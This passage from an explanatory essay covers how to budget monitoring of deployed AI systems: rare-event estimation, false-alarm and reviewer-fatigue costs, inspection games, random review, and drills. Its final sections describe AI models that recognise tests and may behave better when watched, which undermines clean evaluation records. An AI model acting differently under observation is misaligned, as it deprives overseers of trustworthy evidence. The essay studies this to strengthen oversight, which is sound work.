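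To avoid sampling on that scale, they use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then give each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is

(1/k) × the sum over all k answers of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

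Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives the same answer once in five. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered model, the team sees about 100 harmful answers. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability of giving the harmful answer. With 500 samples from the original model, the team would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

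Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples on benchmarks of harmful requests and of milder problems such as flattery and invented facts. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method can go wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model's 1-in-10,000 failures consist of two harmful answers, A with probability 0.00004 and B with probability 0.00006. The altered model gives A with probability 0.2 but B with probability only 0.000006. In a run of 500 samples, the team will almost certainly see A many times and never see B, so its estimate will be about 0.00004, which is 60% too low. In about one run in 300, it will see B, which gets a weight of 10 because the original model is 10 times as likely to give it, and the estimate will jump to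 about 200 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all are too low, and a team that does only one run would have no sign that it had missed anything.

Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by searching for an altered model whose harmful answers resemble the original's. However, they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out any request whose samples contained no failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show the method's accuracy on the rarest failures, which are the ones a disaster alarm would most need to measure.

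It also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack. The experiments covered only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, not agents carrying out long tasks. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on how well the judge identifies harmful answers.

Even an accurate estimate of the probability of harm from one request may be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues had a separate AI model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it ranged from about 1 in a million to 19%. A team should therefore spread its samples over many versions of a request instead of measuring one version precisely.

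The team can also use estimates for many versions to forecast how risky unseen requests will be. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 30% of their reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This removes one weakness of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because the estimates cover any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. However, the method still assumes that future requests will resemble past ones.

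### Estimating without finding a failure

For some disasters, even an altered model may never produce an example. An AI system might also behave well whenever it suspects a test and cause harm only when it sees a real opportunity. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes estimating the probability of such behaviour from the model's structure, without finding an input that triggers it. ARC is a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety.

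ARC gives the example of an imaginary detector that labels an action catastrophic only if 20 measurements are all too high at once. Suppose researchers find the internal model feature that raises each measurement, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not measure a probability that small. But if one hidden cause activates all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Finding such connections is the hard part. At the time of that essay, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

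ARC has since made progress on a simpler problem. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its researchers estimate the average output of small neural networks from their weights, without running the networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, they matched the accuracy of random sampling with, in some cases, less than a hundredth of the computation. The method did even better on rare events. Ten thousand random samples would probably include no examples of a one-in-a-million event, but with the same amount of computation, the method could sometimes estimate its probability to within 30%.

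However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The method can't yet handle the patterns that training creates in the weights, so it is not yet useful for monitoring. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify these patterns and use them in an estimate. The group has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people actually ask a chatbot.

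In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. If the approach fails, the director thinks this may well be clear within 6 to 12 months. A small chance of success could still justify funding the research, given what success would make possible. But a monitoring team can't buy this kind of detection today, so the money should come from a research budget, not from the funds for this year's checks.

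### How better tests change the budget

A more efficient search raises the detection curve but doesn't always justify spending more on the alarm. Suppose a new method lets the invented company search for signs of the disaster with a tenth of the tests, so one unit of spending achieves what ten did before. The next table uses the original detection curve for routine checks and several starting points for the alarm.

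| Chance of detecting the disaster with all 100 units, before the new method | Best alarm spending before | Best alarm spending after | Loss averted a year before | Loss averted a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0 units | 43 units | $0.99 million | $1.07 million |
| 1% | 22 units | 67 units | $1.00 million | $1.46 million |
| 18% | 79 units | 91 units | $2.11 million | $8.72 million |
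| 63% | 95 units | 53 units | $6.35 million | $10.86 million |

The better method moves money from routine checks to the alarm if the disaster was very hard to detect, and from the alarm back to routine checks if the company already had a good chance of detecting it. The largest gain is in the third row, where the old alarm was weak but not useless.

A ranking changes the curve in another way, because it makes only some tests more productive. If a team picks prompts for deep testing at random, each tenth of them contains about a tenth of the hidden failures, so returns stay constant. With Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking for Qwen, the first tenth contains 25% of the hidden failures and the other nine contain about 8% each on average. The ranking therefore creates diminishing returns, and the team has a good reason to run the first tenth of the deep tests but less reason than before to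 run the rest.

Better search methods get more out of the money left after a fixed cost, but they don't remove that cost. The alarm described earlier needs 80 of the company's 100 units to start. A tenfold improvement in search lowers the expected loss at which that alarm becomes worth buying from about $2.5 million a year to about $0.6 million.

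## How many false alarms can a rare-event alarm afford?

A rare-event alarm on a deployed AI system has to pick out a few harmful actions from a very large number of harmless ones, and people have to read whatever it flags. Paying people to do this can easily cost more than the detector, so a team should estimate that cost before buying the alarm.

### Ten harmful actions in ten million

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a month, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 9 of the harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes per flag, reading them all takes about 1,670 hours a month, which is full-time work for at least ten people. They find one harmful action in every 1,100 flags.

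For half of its flags to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 1.1 million. Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) assumes that an analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, and calculates that at typical false alarm rates and 2011 data volumes, every shift would need over 37,000 analysts.

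A team can also work out its tolerable false alarm rate from its review capacity. Two reviewers with a combined 300 hours a month can read 1,800 flags, so they can keep up with a false alarm rate of about 0.018%. If the rate is 0.1%, they will have about 8,200 unread flags after the first month, and a new flag at the end of that queue will wait four and a half months to be read.

### Adding a second stage

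A second detector can check the flags before people do. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, it would pass on about 8 of the 9 true flags and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Reading these 108 flags would take 18 hours. The second detector would examine about 10,000 actions a month instead of 10 million, so it could cost a thousand times as much per action as the first for about the same total. Security teams use similar filters. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that prioritises alerts for analysts.

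| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Review time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9 | 10,000 | 1,670 hours |
| Two stages that err independently | 8 | 100 | 18 hours |
| Two stages, where the second passes on 20% of the first's false flags | 8 | 2,000 | 335 hours |

The 18-hour figure holds only if the two stages err independently, meaning that a harmless action flagged by the first detector is no more likely than any other harmless action to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue. For example, almost any detector would flag a harmless script that deletes thousands of old files. If the second stage also flags 20% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers need 335 hours. A team should therefore measure the second stage's false alarm rate on actions that the first stage has already flagged.

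Shared errors are less of a problem among the harmful actions. If both detectors miss the same one of ten harmful actions and flag the other nine, reviewers see all 9 true flags. With independent errors, each extra stage misses some harmful actions that the earlier ones had flagged, so reviewers would see about 8 after two stages. The two stages in Anthropic's Claude Code, described earlier, together wrongly flag far fewer actions than the first stage alone but miss more real cases.

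Human reviewers are another stage, but their errors aren't independent of the detector's if they can see its verdict. *The message matters*, a study of searches for rare cancers, found that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected the cancers. A team that wants an independent second opinion could hide the detector's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

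### When a flag is worth reading

Most detectors produce a score, and the team has to decide how high it must be before a person looks. Let b be the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that a reviewer would have prevented. If an action has a probability p of being harmful, flagging it wastes (1 − p)F on average and ignoring it loses pM. The team should flag the action when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

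p/(1 − p) > F/M.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the base-rate odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the number of times more likely the evidence is to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one. The team should therefore flag an action when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b)/b) × (F/M).

In the example, b is one in a million. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $20 and a miss costs $1 million, the threshold is 999,999 × 20/1,000,000, or about 20. An action that just reaches the threshold has only a 1-in-50,000 chance of being harmful. The action is still worth reading, because reading 50,000 such actions at $20 each costs $1 million and prevents, on average, one $1 million loss.

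A flag from the first detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001 = 900, far above the threshold of 20. Reading all 10,000 flags costs about $200,000 a month and prevents $9 million in losses. If a miss costs only $10,000, the threshold rises to 2,000, and reading the flags costs more than twice as much as the losses it prevents. A flag from both detectors has a ratio of 900 × 90 = 81,000 if their errors are independent, which is above both thresholds.

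At $1 million per miss, the company would do better without the second stage if it could hire enough reviewers. Each month, the second stage saves $198,000 in reading but lets through an average of 0.9 more harmful actions, which cost $900,000. It saves money overall only if a miss costs less than about $220,000.

The formula uses a fixed cost of $20 for every false alarm. When reviewers have no spare time, reading a false flag also means leaving another flag unread, so the real cost is higher. The team should then read the flags in order of how much loss each is likely to prevent, and stop when the hours run out. The threshold also rises tenfold if the base rate is one in 10 million instead of one in a million, and a team that has seen few harmful actions can easily misjudge the rate by that much.

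### What false alarms do to people

A false alarm also does more harm if it makes people slower or less careful in responding to the next alarm. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which monitors and other devices raised 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. They then timed the nurses' responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room.

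| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ward | Time to respond to 90% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times as long after the most alarms as after the fewest. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slowest responses became much slower. Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The study was observational and too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and a very sick patient could set off more alarms and keep the nurse busier. The 16-minute figure comes from only 27 alarms.

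A later study at the same hospital filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that response times grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. Nurses also responded more slowly when they knew family members were in the room, perhaps because a relative could call for help. Some of the slow responses may therefore have been sensible, but a reviewer reading agent logs may have no such backup.

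Many hospital alarms are also short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors waited 30 seconds before sounding, they would raise far fewer alarms, but staff would learn of every real emergency half a minute later. An AI team faces the same choice when it decides whether to flag a single suspicious action or wait for another one.

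*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) provides stronger evidence about causation because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Volunteers at a US university judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other. The researchers excluded one person for inattention, leaving 51.

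The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group, but most of that gap arises because a smaller share of its alarms were true. A reviewer who catches 83% of true alarms and wrongly accepts 21% of false ones has a precision of 80% when 25 of 50 alarms are true, but only 39% when 7 of 50 are. The two groups also judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, so there is little sign that false alarms made anyone's judgement worse.

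Sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups in the experiment either. Median sensitivity was 83% in the first group and 86% in the second, but mean sensitivity was lower in the second group, at 69% compared with 78%. Each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms, and sessions lasted about an hour, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect and couldn't have detected one that builds up over months. An earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails when these were rare, but only when about 99% of the emails were harmless. About 93% of the flags from our two-stage alarm are false, compared with 99.9% of those from the single detector.

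Working security teams face proportions closer to the single detector's. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 115.6 million network alerts from a nine-person security team at a US supercomputing centre. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At the lower rate, each member would have had to read almost 2,700 alerts a day. The centre has handled some alerts automatically since 2020. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts.

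About half of those alerts were benign triggers, the term security staff use when a rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, who surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, also found that practitioners attribute most false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate detector may not help much with these, because the activity does match the rule. The detector would need information about the context, such as the fact that an engineer had asked the agent to delete the database.

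Teams often respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to their rules. This saves time immediately, but it can reduce sensitivity without anyone noticing. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Many of those exceptions may be sound, but a team could give each one an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

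### A simulated reviewer who tires

Some developers make an AI agent pause for a person's approval before it takes a risky action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to study how many actions to send to that person. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to allow. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer received every action that scored above a threshold.

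Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
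| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than sending 64% of them. Turan makes clear that this result comes from the assumption that the reviewer tires, not from evidence about real people. If all 125 actions arrived in random order, the fatigue formula alone would make the reviewer miss about half of the dangerous ones. Real reviewers might tire sooner or recover after a break, and they make mistakes even when fresh.

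The percentages also come from an unusual set of actions, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and two-thirds of them were dangerous. Turan treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes an action worth flagging if its chance of being catastrophic exceeds about 2%. A quarter of the 125 actions were in the worst class, so before Turan took fatigue into account, the best policy under this weighting was to send almost everything to the reviewer. If only one action in a million were catastrophic, flagging an action under the same weighting would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20,000.

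If people tire in roughly this way, hiring may help more than adjusting the threshold. Doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 reduces the danger let through from 42% to 22%, while choosing the best threshold instead of sending everything reduces it only from 57% to 42%. A developer could also give each reviewer shorter shifts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this, along with enforced breaks and regular rotation between tasks.

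### When the response comes too late

An alarm's value is limited by how much harm the response can prevent. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the retailer Target, where alerts went off before the attack but the security team did not act on them. At the supercomputing centre, staff detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. A team busy with one investigation may have nobody free for the next alarm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list ways that systems of several AI agents can fail, including oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene.

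To budget for this, a team can multiply the alarm's value by the chance that the response comes in time. The invented company's best split, about 5 units for routine checks and 95 for the alarm, assumed that detecting the disaster always prevents it. If the response comes in time in only one case in five, the company can avert at most $2 million of the $10 million expected loss. The first units of the budget then avert more loss if spent on routine checks ($50,000 each) than on the alarm ($20,000 each). The best split becomes about 32 units for routine checks and 68 for the alarm, which averts $1.79 million a year, compared with $1.45 million under the old split.

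Improving the response can avert far more losses than improving detection. If the response came in time in two out of five cases instead of one out of five, the best split of the budget would avert $2.84 million in losses a year. The company could spend up to 47 of its 100 units on that improvement and still do no worse than before. Spending one more unit on detection would avert about $10,000 more.

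The fastest response is to have software suspend an agent as soon as the detector flags an action. But a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work as well as taking up a reviewer's time. If each interruption costs $200, the cost of a false alarm in the earlier example rises from $20 to $220, and the likelihood ratio needed for a flag rises from 20 to 220. A developer could use the higher threshold for suspending agents and the lower one for sending flags to reviewers.

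### Drills and planted cases

The invented company's alarm may never sound for a real disaster. A software update could disconnect it from the logs without anyone noticing, and without tests, the fault could last until a disaster happened. If the company tests the whole alarm once a quarter, a fault like this lasts about six and a half weeks on average before someone finds it.

Reviewers also need practice, because even experts miss rare things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The service's expert readers missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists who later examined the same 100 cases in a session where cancers were common. Breast screening finds about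 three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Cancers are thus far more common there than harmful actions are in our example, although about 75 in every 1,000 flags are true after the second stage.

Planted cases are also the most practical way to measure how often reviewers miss something rare. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 2% of items have a defect, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into security teams' systems and scoring the analysts' reports.

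If reviewers catch all of 30 planted cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 10% of such cases. The team shouldn't plant all 30 in one month, because adding them to the 108 flags that reviewers normally read would raise the share that look harmful from 7.5% to 28% and make the work easier than usual. Planting three a month would raise the share to only 10%, but the test would take ten months.

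These test cases can take more staff time than the work they test. Reading 30 of them takes only 5 hours, but if a convincing one takes eight hours to write, the set takes 245 hours in total. Reading the real flags takes 180 hours over the same ten months. A team should include the time spent on test cases when it compares an alarm with routine checks. Reusing cases reduces that time, as long as reviewers don't start to recognise them.

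A fake flag planted in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, while a harmless imitation of an attack in the agents' own environment also tests the detectors and the people who have to respond. The imitation attack costs more and could disrupt real work, so a team might run one a few times a year and plant fake flags in between.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted case should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might then flag everything. Retraining may help only modestly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before their hospital introduced a manual and 46.9%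 afterwards.

Drills may be worth their cost even if the team doubts that they work. Suppose the invented company spends 10 units on drills, and as a result it responds in time in two out of five cases instead of one out of five. The other 90 units then avert $2.65 million in losses a year, compared with $1.79 million without drills. If the drills change nothing, the company loses about $106,000 a year. On these figures, drills are worth buying if they have at least a 1-in-9 chance of working.

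Frequent drills create their own false-alarm problem. If the company runs four a year and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, staff would go through about 400 drills for every real event and could reasonably assume that any alarm was another drill. The company should therefore require them to respond fully to every alarm until someone outside the response team confirms that it is a drill.

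## What changes when the monitored party reacts to the checks?

A monitored party can change its behaviour in response to checks. A customer who wants help with a weapon can try whichever product has the weakest checks, a firm can tidy up before an inspection it knows about, and an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Nearly all the calculations so far, like Press's square-root rule for screening, assume that a hazard stays the same when a team starts looking for it, as a software bug does.

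### Two targets and one unit of coverage

Suppose a company has two systems that someone could misuse. Misuse of the first would cost $10 million and misuse of the second $4 million. The company has one unit of coverage to divide between them. A full unit on one system stops every attempt there, and a fraction of a unit stops that fraction of attempts.

If harm strikes the two systems at random with equal probability, coverage always averts more loss on the larger target, so the company should put all its coverage there. The average loss per attempt is then half of $4 million, or $2 million.

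An opponent who can see this division will attack the smaller target and cause a $4 million loss every time. Let c be the share of coverage on the larger target. An attack there costs the company 10(1 − c) on average, and an attack on the smaller target costs 4c. The opponent picks whichever is greater. Moving coverage from one target to the other lowers one of these losses and raises the other, so the company does best when they are equal:

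10(1 − c) = 4c.

This gives c = 10/14, or about 71%, and an expected loss of about $2.9 million wherever the opponent attacks.

| Coverage of larger target | Coverage of smaller target | Average loss, random hazard | Average loss, opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 71% | 29% | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 50% | 50% | $3.5 million | $5.0 million |
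| 0% | 100% | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |

Even against an opponent, an even split is worse than putting everything on the larger target. A company that doesn't know whether it faces an opponent or a random hazard should choose the 71% split if it thinks an opponent is at least 43% likely, and otherwise put everything on the larger target.

With more targets, the company equalises the losses in the same way and gives no coverage to any target that would cost less than the equalised loss. A third system with a $2 million loss would get no coverage here, because the opponent would gain less by attacking it than by attacking either of the others.

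In this game, the invented company has little reason to move money from its disaster alarm to routine checks, because an opponent who could cause either a $10,000 failure or a $1 billion disaster would choose the disaster unless the alarm were almost perfect. The result is more useful for dividing the alarm's own budget among several routes to a disaster. If the team leaves one route unwatched because it is somewhat less harmful than the others, an opponent will probably use it.

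The company may be able to do better if it knows what the opponent wants. If the opponent gains equally from either target, covering the larger one slightly more than half the time is enough to send the opponent to the smaller one, and the loss falls to just over $2 million. But if the opponent actually wants to do as much damage as possible, the loss is almost $5 million. The 71% split keeps the loss at $2.9 million in both cases.

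### Inspection games

An opponent can also choose when to act. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party who may gain by breaking the rules. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed an early one. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

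*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalizes Dresher's game. An inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The inspected party sees each inspection, and an inspection reveals a violation only if both happen in the same period. If discovery ends the game but brings no further penalty, the inspector should choose the m periods at random, with every possible set equally likely.

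With three inspections in twelve months, the chance of one in January is 3/12, or 25%. The chance in February rises to 3/11 if there was no inspection in January and falls to 2/11 if there was. A firm planning a single violation faces a 25% chance of discovery on average, whether it acts in January, waits until December or adjusts its plan as the year goes on.

A penalty for violations gives the inspector a reason to delay inspections. With one inspection a year and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, the inspector does best to choose each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and December with probability 2/13. A firm that waits until December can see whether the inspection is still to come, and obey the rules if it is. The inspector offsets this advantage by making a December inspection more likely, in which case the firm has waited without gaining anything.

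The inspector gains more by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance and committing to them. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can verify. The firm then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Without the commitment, an inspector who expected good behaviour would be tempted to skip the inspection, and a firm that knew this would sometimes cheat.

For example, suppose an inspector can make three inspections in twelve months, and a firm that intends one violation faces a penalty equal to its gain. If a violation that the inspector catches does half as much harm as one that succeeds, von Stengel's formulas imply that commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss by over a third. The remaining loss occurs when the firm waits until the inspector has used all three inspections and then cheats.

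An inspector can close that gap by inspecting with a fixed probability each month, such as 25%, instead of making a fixed number of inspections. The firm then never knows that it is safe from inspection, but the inspector's workload varies. At 25% a month, the inspector expects three inspections a year but has about a 5% chance of making six or more.

### Random and scheduled checks at the same cost

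A simple example explains why random checks usually deter more than scheduled ones. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 in any month when it skips a safety step, but loses that saving and pays a $400,000 fine if an inspector comes. If the chance of inspection is p, skipping the step pays on average when

(1 − p) × $100,000 > p × $400,000,

which means when p is below 20%. If the inspector announces three visits a year, the firm will follow the rules in those three months and skip the step in the other nine. If the inspector draws at random with a 25% chance each month, the firm will follow the rules all year, for the same average number of visits.

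This works only if the chance of inspection is high enough. With two random visits a year, the chance each month is about 17%, so the firm skips the step every month and accepts the occasional fine. The inspector would do better to draw the two visits from only nine months and announce which nine. The chance in each of those months would be 22%, and the firm would comply in all of them. Deterrence therefore has increasing returns up to the threshold, which is a reason to concentrate a small inspection budget.

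Randomly timed checks take longer on average to catch faults that don't react to monitoring. With ten checks a year, an average fault runs for about 18 days if the checks are evenly spaced and twice as long if their timing is completely random. As a compromise, a team can divide the year into ten equal periods and check on a random day in each, which lets a fault run for 21 days on average. But anyone who sees the check happen will know that there won't be another until the next period. Teams should probably use a regular schedule to check for broken software, but not to check on people.

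*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) shows that inspection is especially important when the harm is rare. It models a firm deciding whether to pay for a safety measure. If the firm skips the measure, it loses its payment when harm follows or when a random inspection reveals what it did. Suppose the payment is $10 million, the measure costs $1 million and skipping it causes a disaster 1% of the time. Without inspections, skipping the measure saves the firm $1 million and loses it only $100,000 on average, so the firm skips it. A 9.1% chance of inspection is enough to make the firm pay for the measure. In this case, routine checks prevent disasters by changing the firm's behaviour, without anyone having to detect a disaster.

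Fallah and Jordan also studied an inspector who must divide a limited budget among many firms. In one case, the firms differed only in how much they cost to inspect, and the inspector ignored a large share of the expensive ones. A firm can exploit this by making itself more expensive to inspect. The earlier formula for regular checks has the same weakness, since it assigns fewer checks where they cost more. To discourage this, a regulator could require access to records in a standard form or charge the firm for the extra cost. An outside assessor who arrives unannounced also gives a developer less time to prepare.

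### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this kind of game to plan patrols. They could not watch every road and terminal at once, and their old vehicle checkpoints followed a repeating sequence that an attacker could learn. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that draws checkpoint locations at random. Later that year they extended it to patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs.

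*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR treats the police as a leader who commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker as a follower who studies the patrols before choosing a target. It allows for several types of attacker and gives more weight to targets where an attack would do more harm. The police can let attackers know how the system works, because it protects the airport by making each day's draw unpredictable.

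Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) calculated in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. However, the calculation uses ARMOR's own model of attackers, and two of the evaluators had helped to design the system. ARMOR's schedules also did better than equal-probability schedules in laboratory games where volunteers played the attacker, although volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

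Evidence from the airport is much weaker. Checkpoint searches found firearms at seven stops in January 2009, but Taylor and colleagues call these data "not conclusive", and no comparable figures exist from before ARMOR. A larger security budget had paid for more checkpoints, so even a before-and-after comparison could not have isolated the effect of the random schedule. Nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred. An attacker may also have gone elsewhere, which the airport police could count as a success but a national regulator could not.

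The schedules also depend on experts' estimates of how much attackers and police would gain or lose at each target. Multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four barely changed ARMOR's schedules, but Taylor and colleagues warn that other errors could change them completely. An AI developer would have to estimate the stakes for misusers it doesn't know. It could more easily copy the use of software to select sessions at random. People are bad at being random, so a reviewer who picks sessions by hand may well fall into a pattern.

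### Models that recognise tests

Unannounced timing doesn't help if the monitored party can recognise the check itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models records of conversations and agent tasks and asked whether each record came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than the older ones from the same company.

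These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice it unprompted or act on it. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly. The records of real use came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic.

Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

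The first possibility undermines a clean record. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate will be only 0.1%. If r is the share of tests it recognises, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r)).

A team then needs 3,000 clean tests, instead of 300, to rule out a 1% failure rate. If the model recognises every test, the team can't rule out that rate with any number of clean tests. The team usually doesn't know r, and can't infer it from the scores above, because a score of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognises 89% of tests.

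Repeating a standard test many times reduces random error but not this bias. Repeats still help find ordinary faults, such as a broken filter, that don't depend on whether the model recognises the test. For behaviour that might depend on it, the team should spend more on realistic tests. By the formula above, a test that the model recognises half the time provides five times as much evidence as one it recognises 90% of the time, so it is worth up to five times the price. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

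Reviewing a random sample of real sessions avoids much of the problem, because the behaviour occurred in real use and the reviewers choose the sessions afterwards.

It is less clear that random review would deter a model. The inspection results apply to a party that weighs its gain against the chance and consequences of being caught. A firm does this when it compares a possible fine with the money it would save by breaking a rule. But some attackers will go ahead however likely they are to be caught, and nobody has established that a higher chance of review makes a model behave better. A team should therefore justify the cost of reviewing a model's logs by what the reviewers are likely to find.

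## What if the estimated probability of disaster is wrong?

The invented company's best split depends on the assumption that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 each year. A real company would have to guess that figure, and a guess about something that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Let V be the disaster's expected loss in millions of dollars a year. With the original detection curves and a budget of 100 units, the best amount to spend on routine checks is

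x₁ = (1 + ln(5/V))/0.06

units, or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. This gives the earlier results of 5 units at V = 10 and 43 at V = 1. If the company has overstated the expected loss a hundredfold, it should spend 82 units on routine checks. If V is really above about 13.6, the alarm should get the whole budget.

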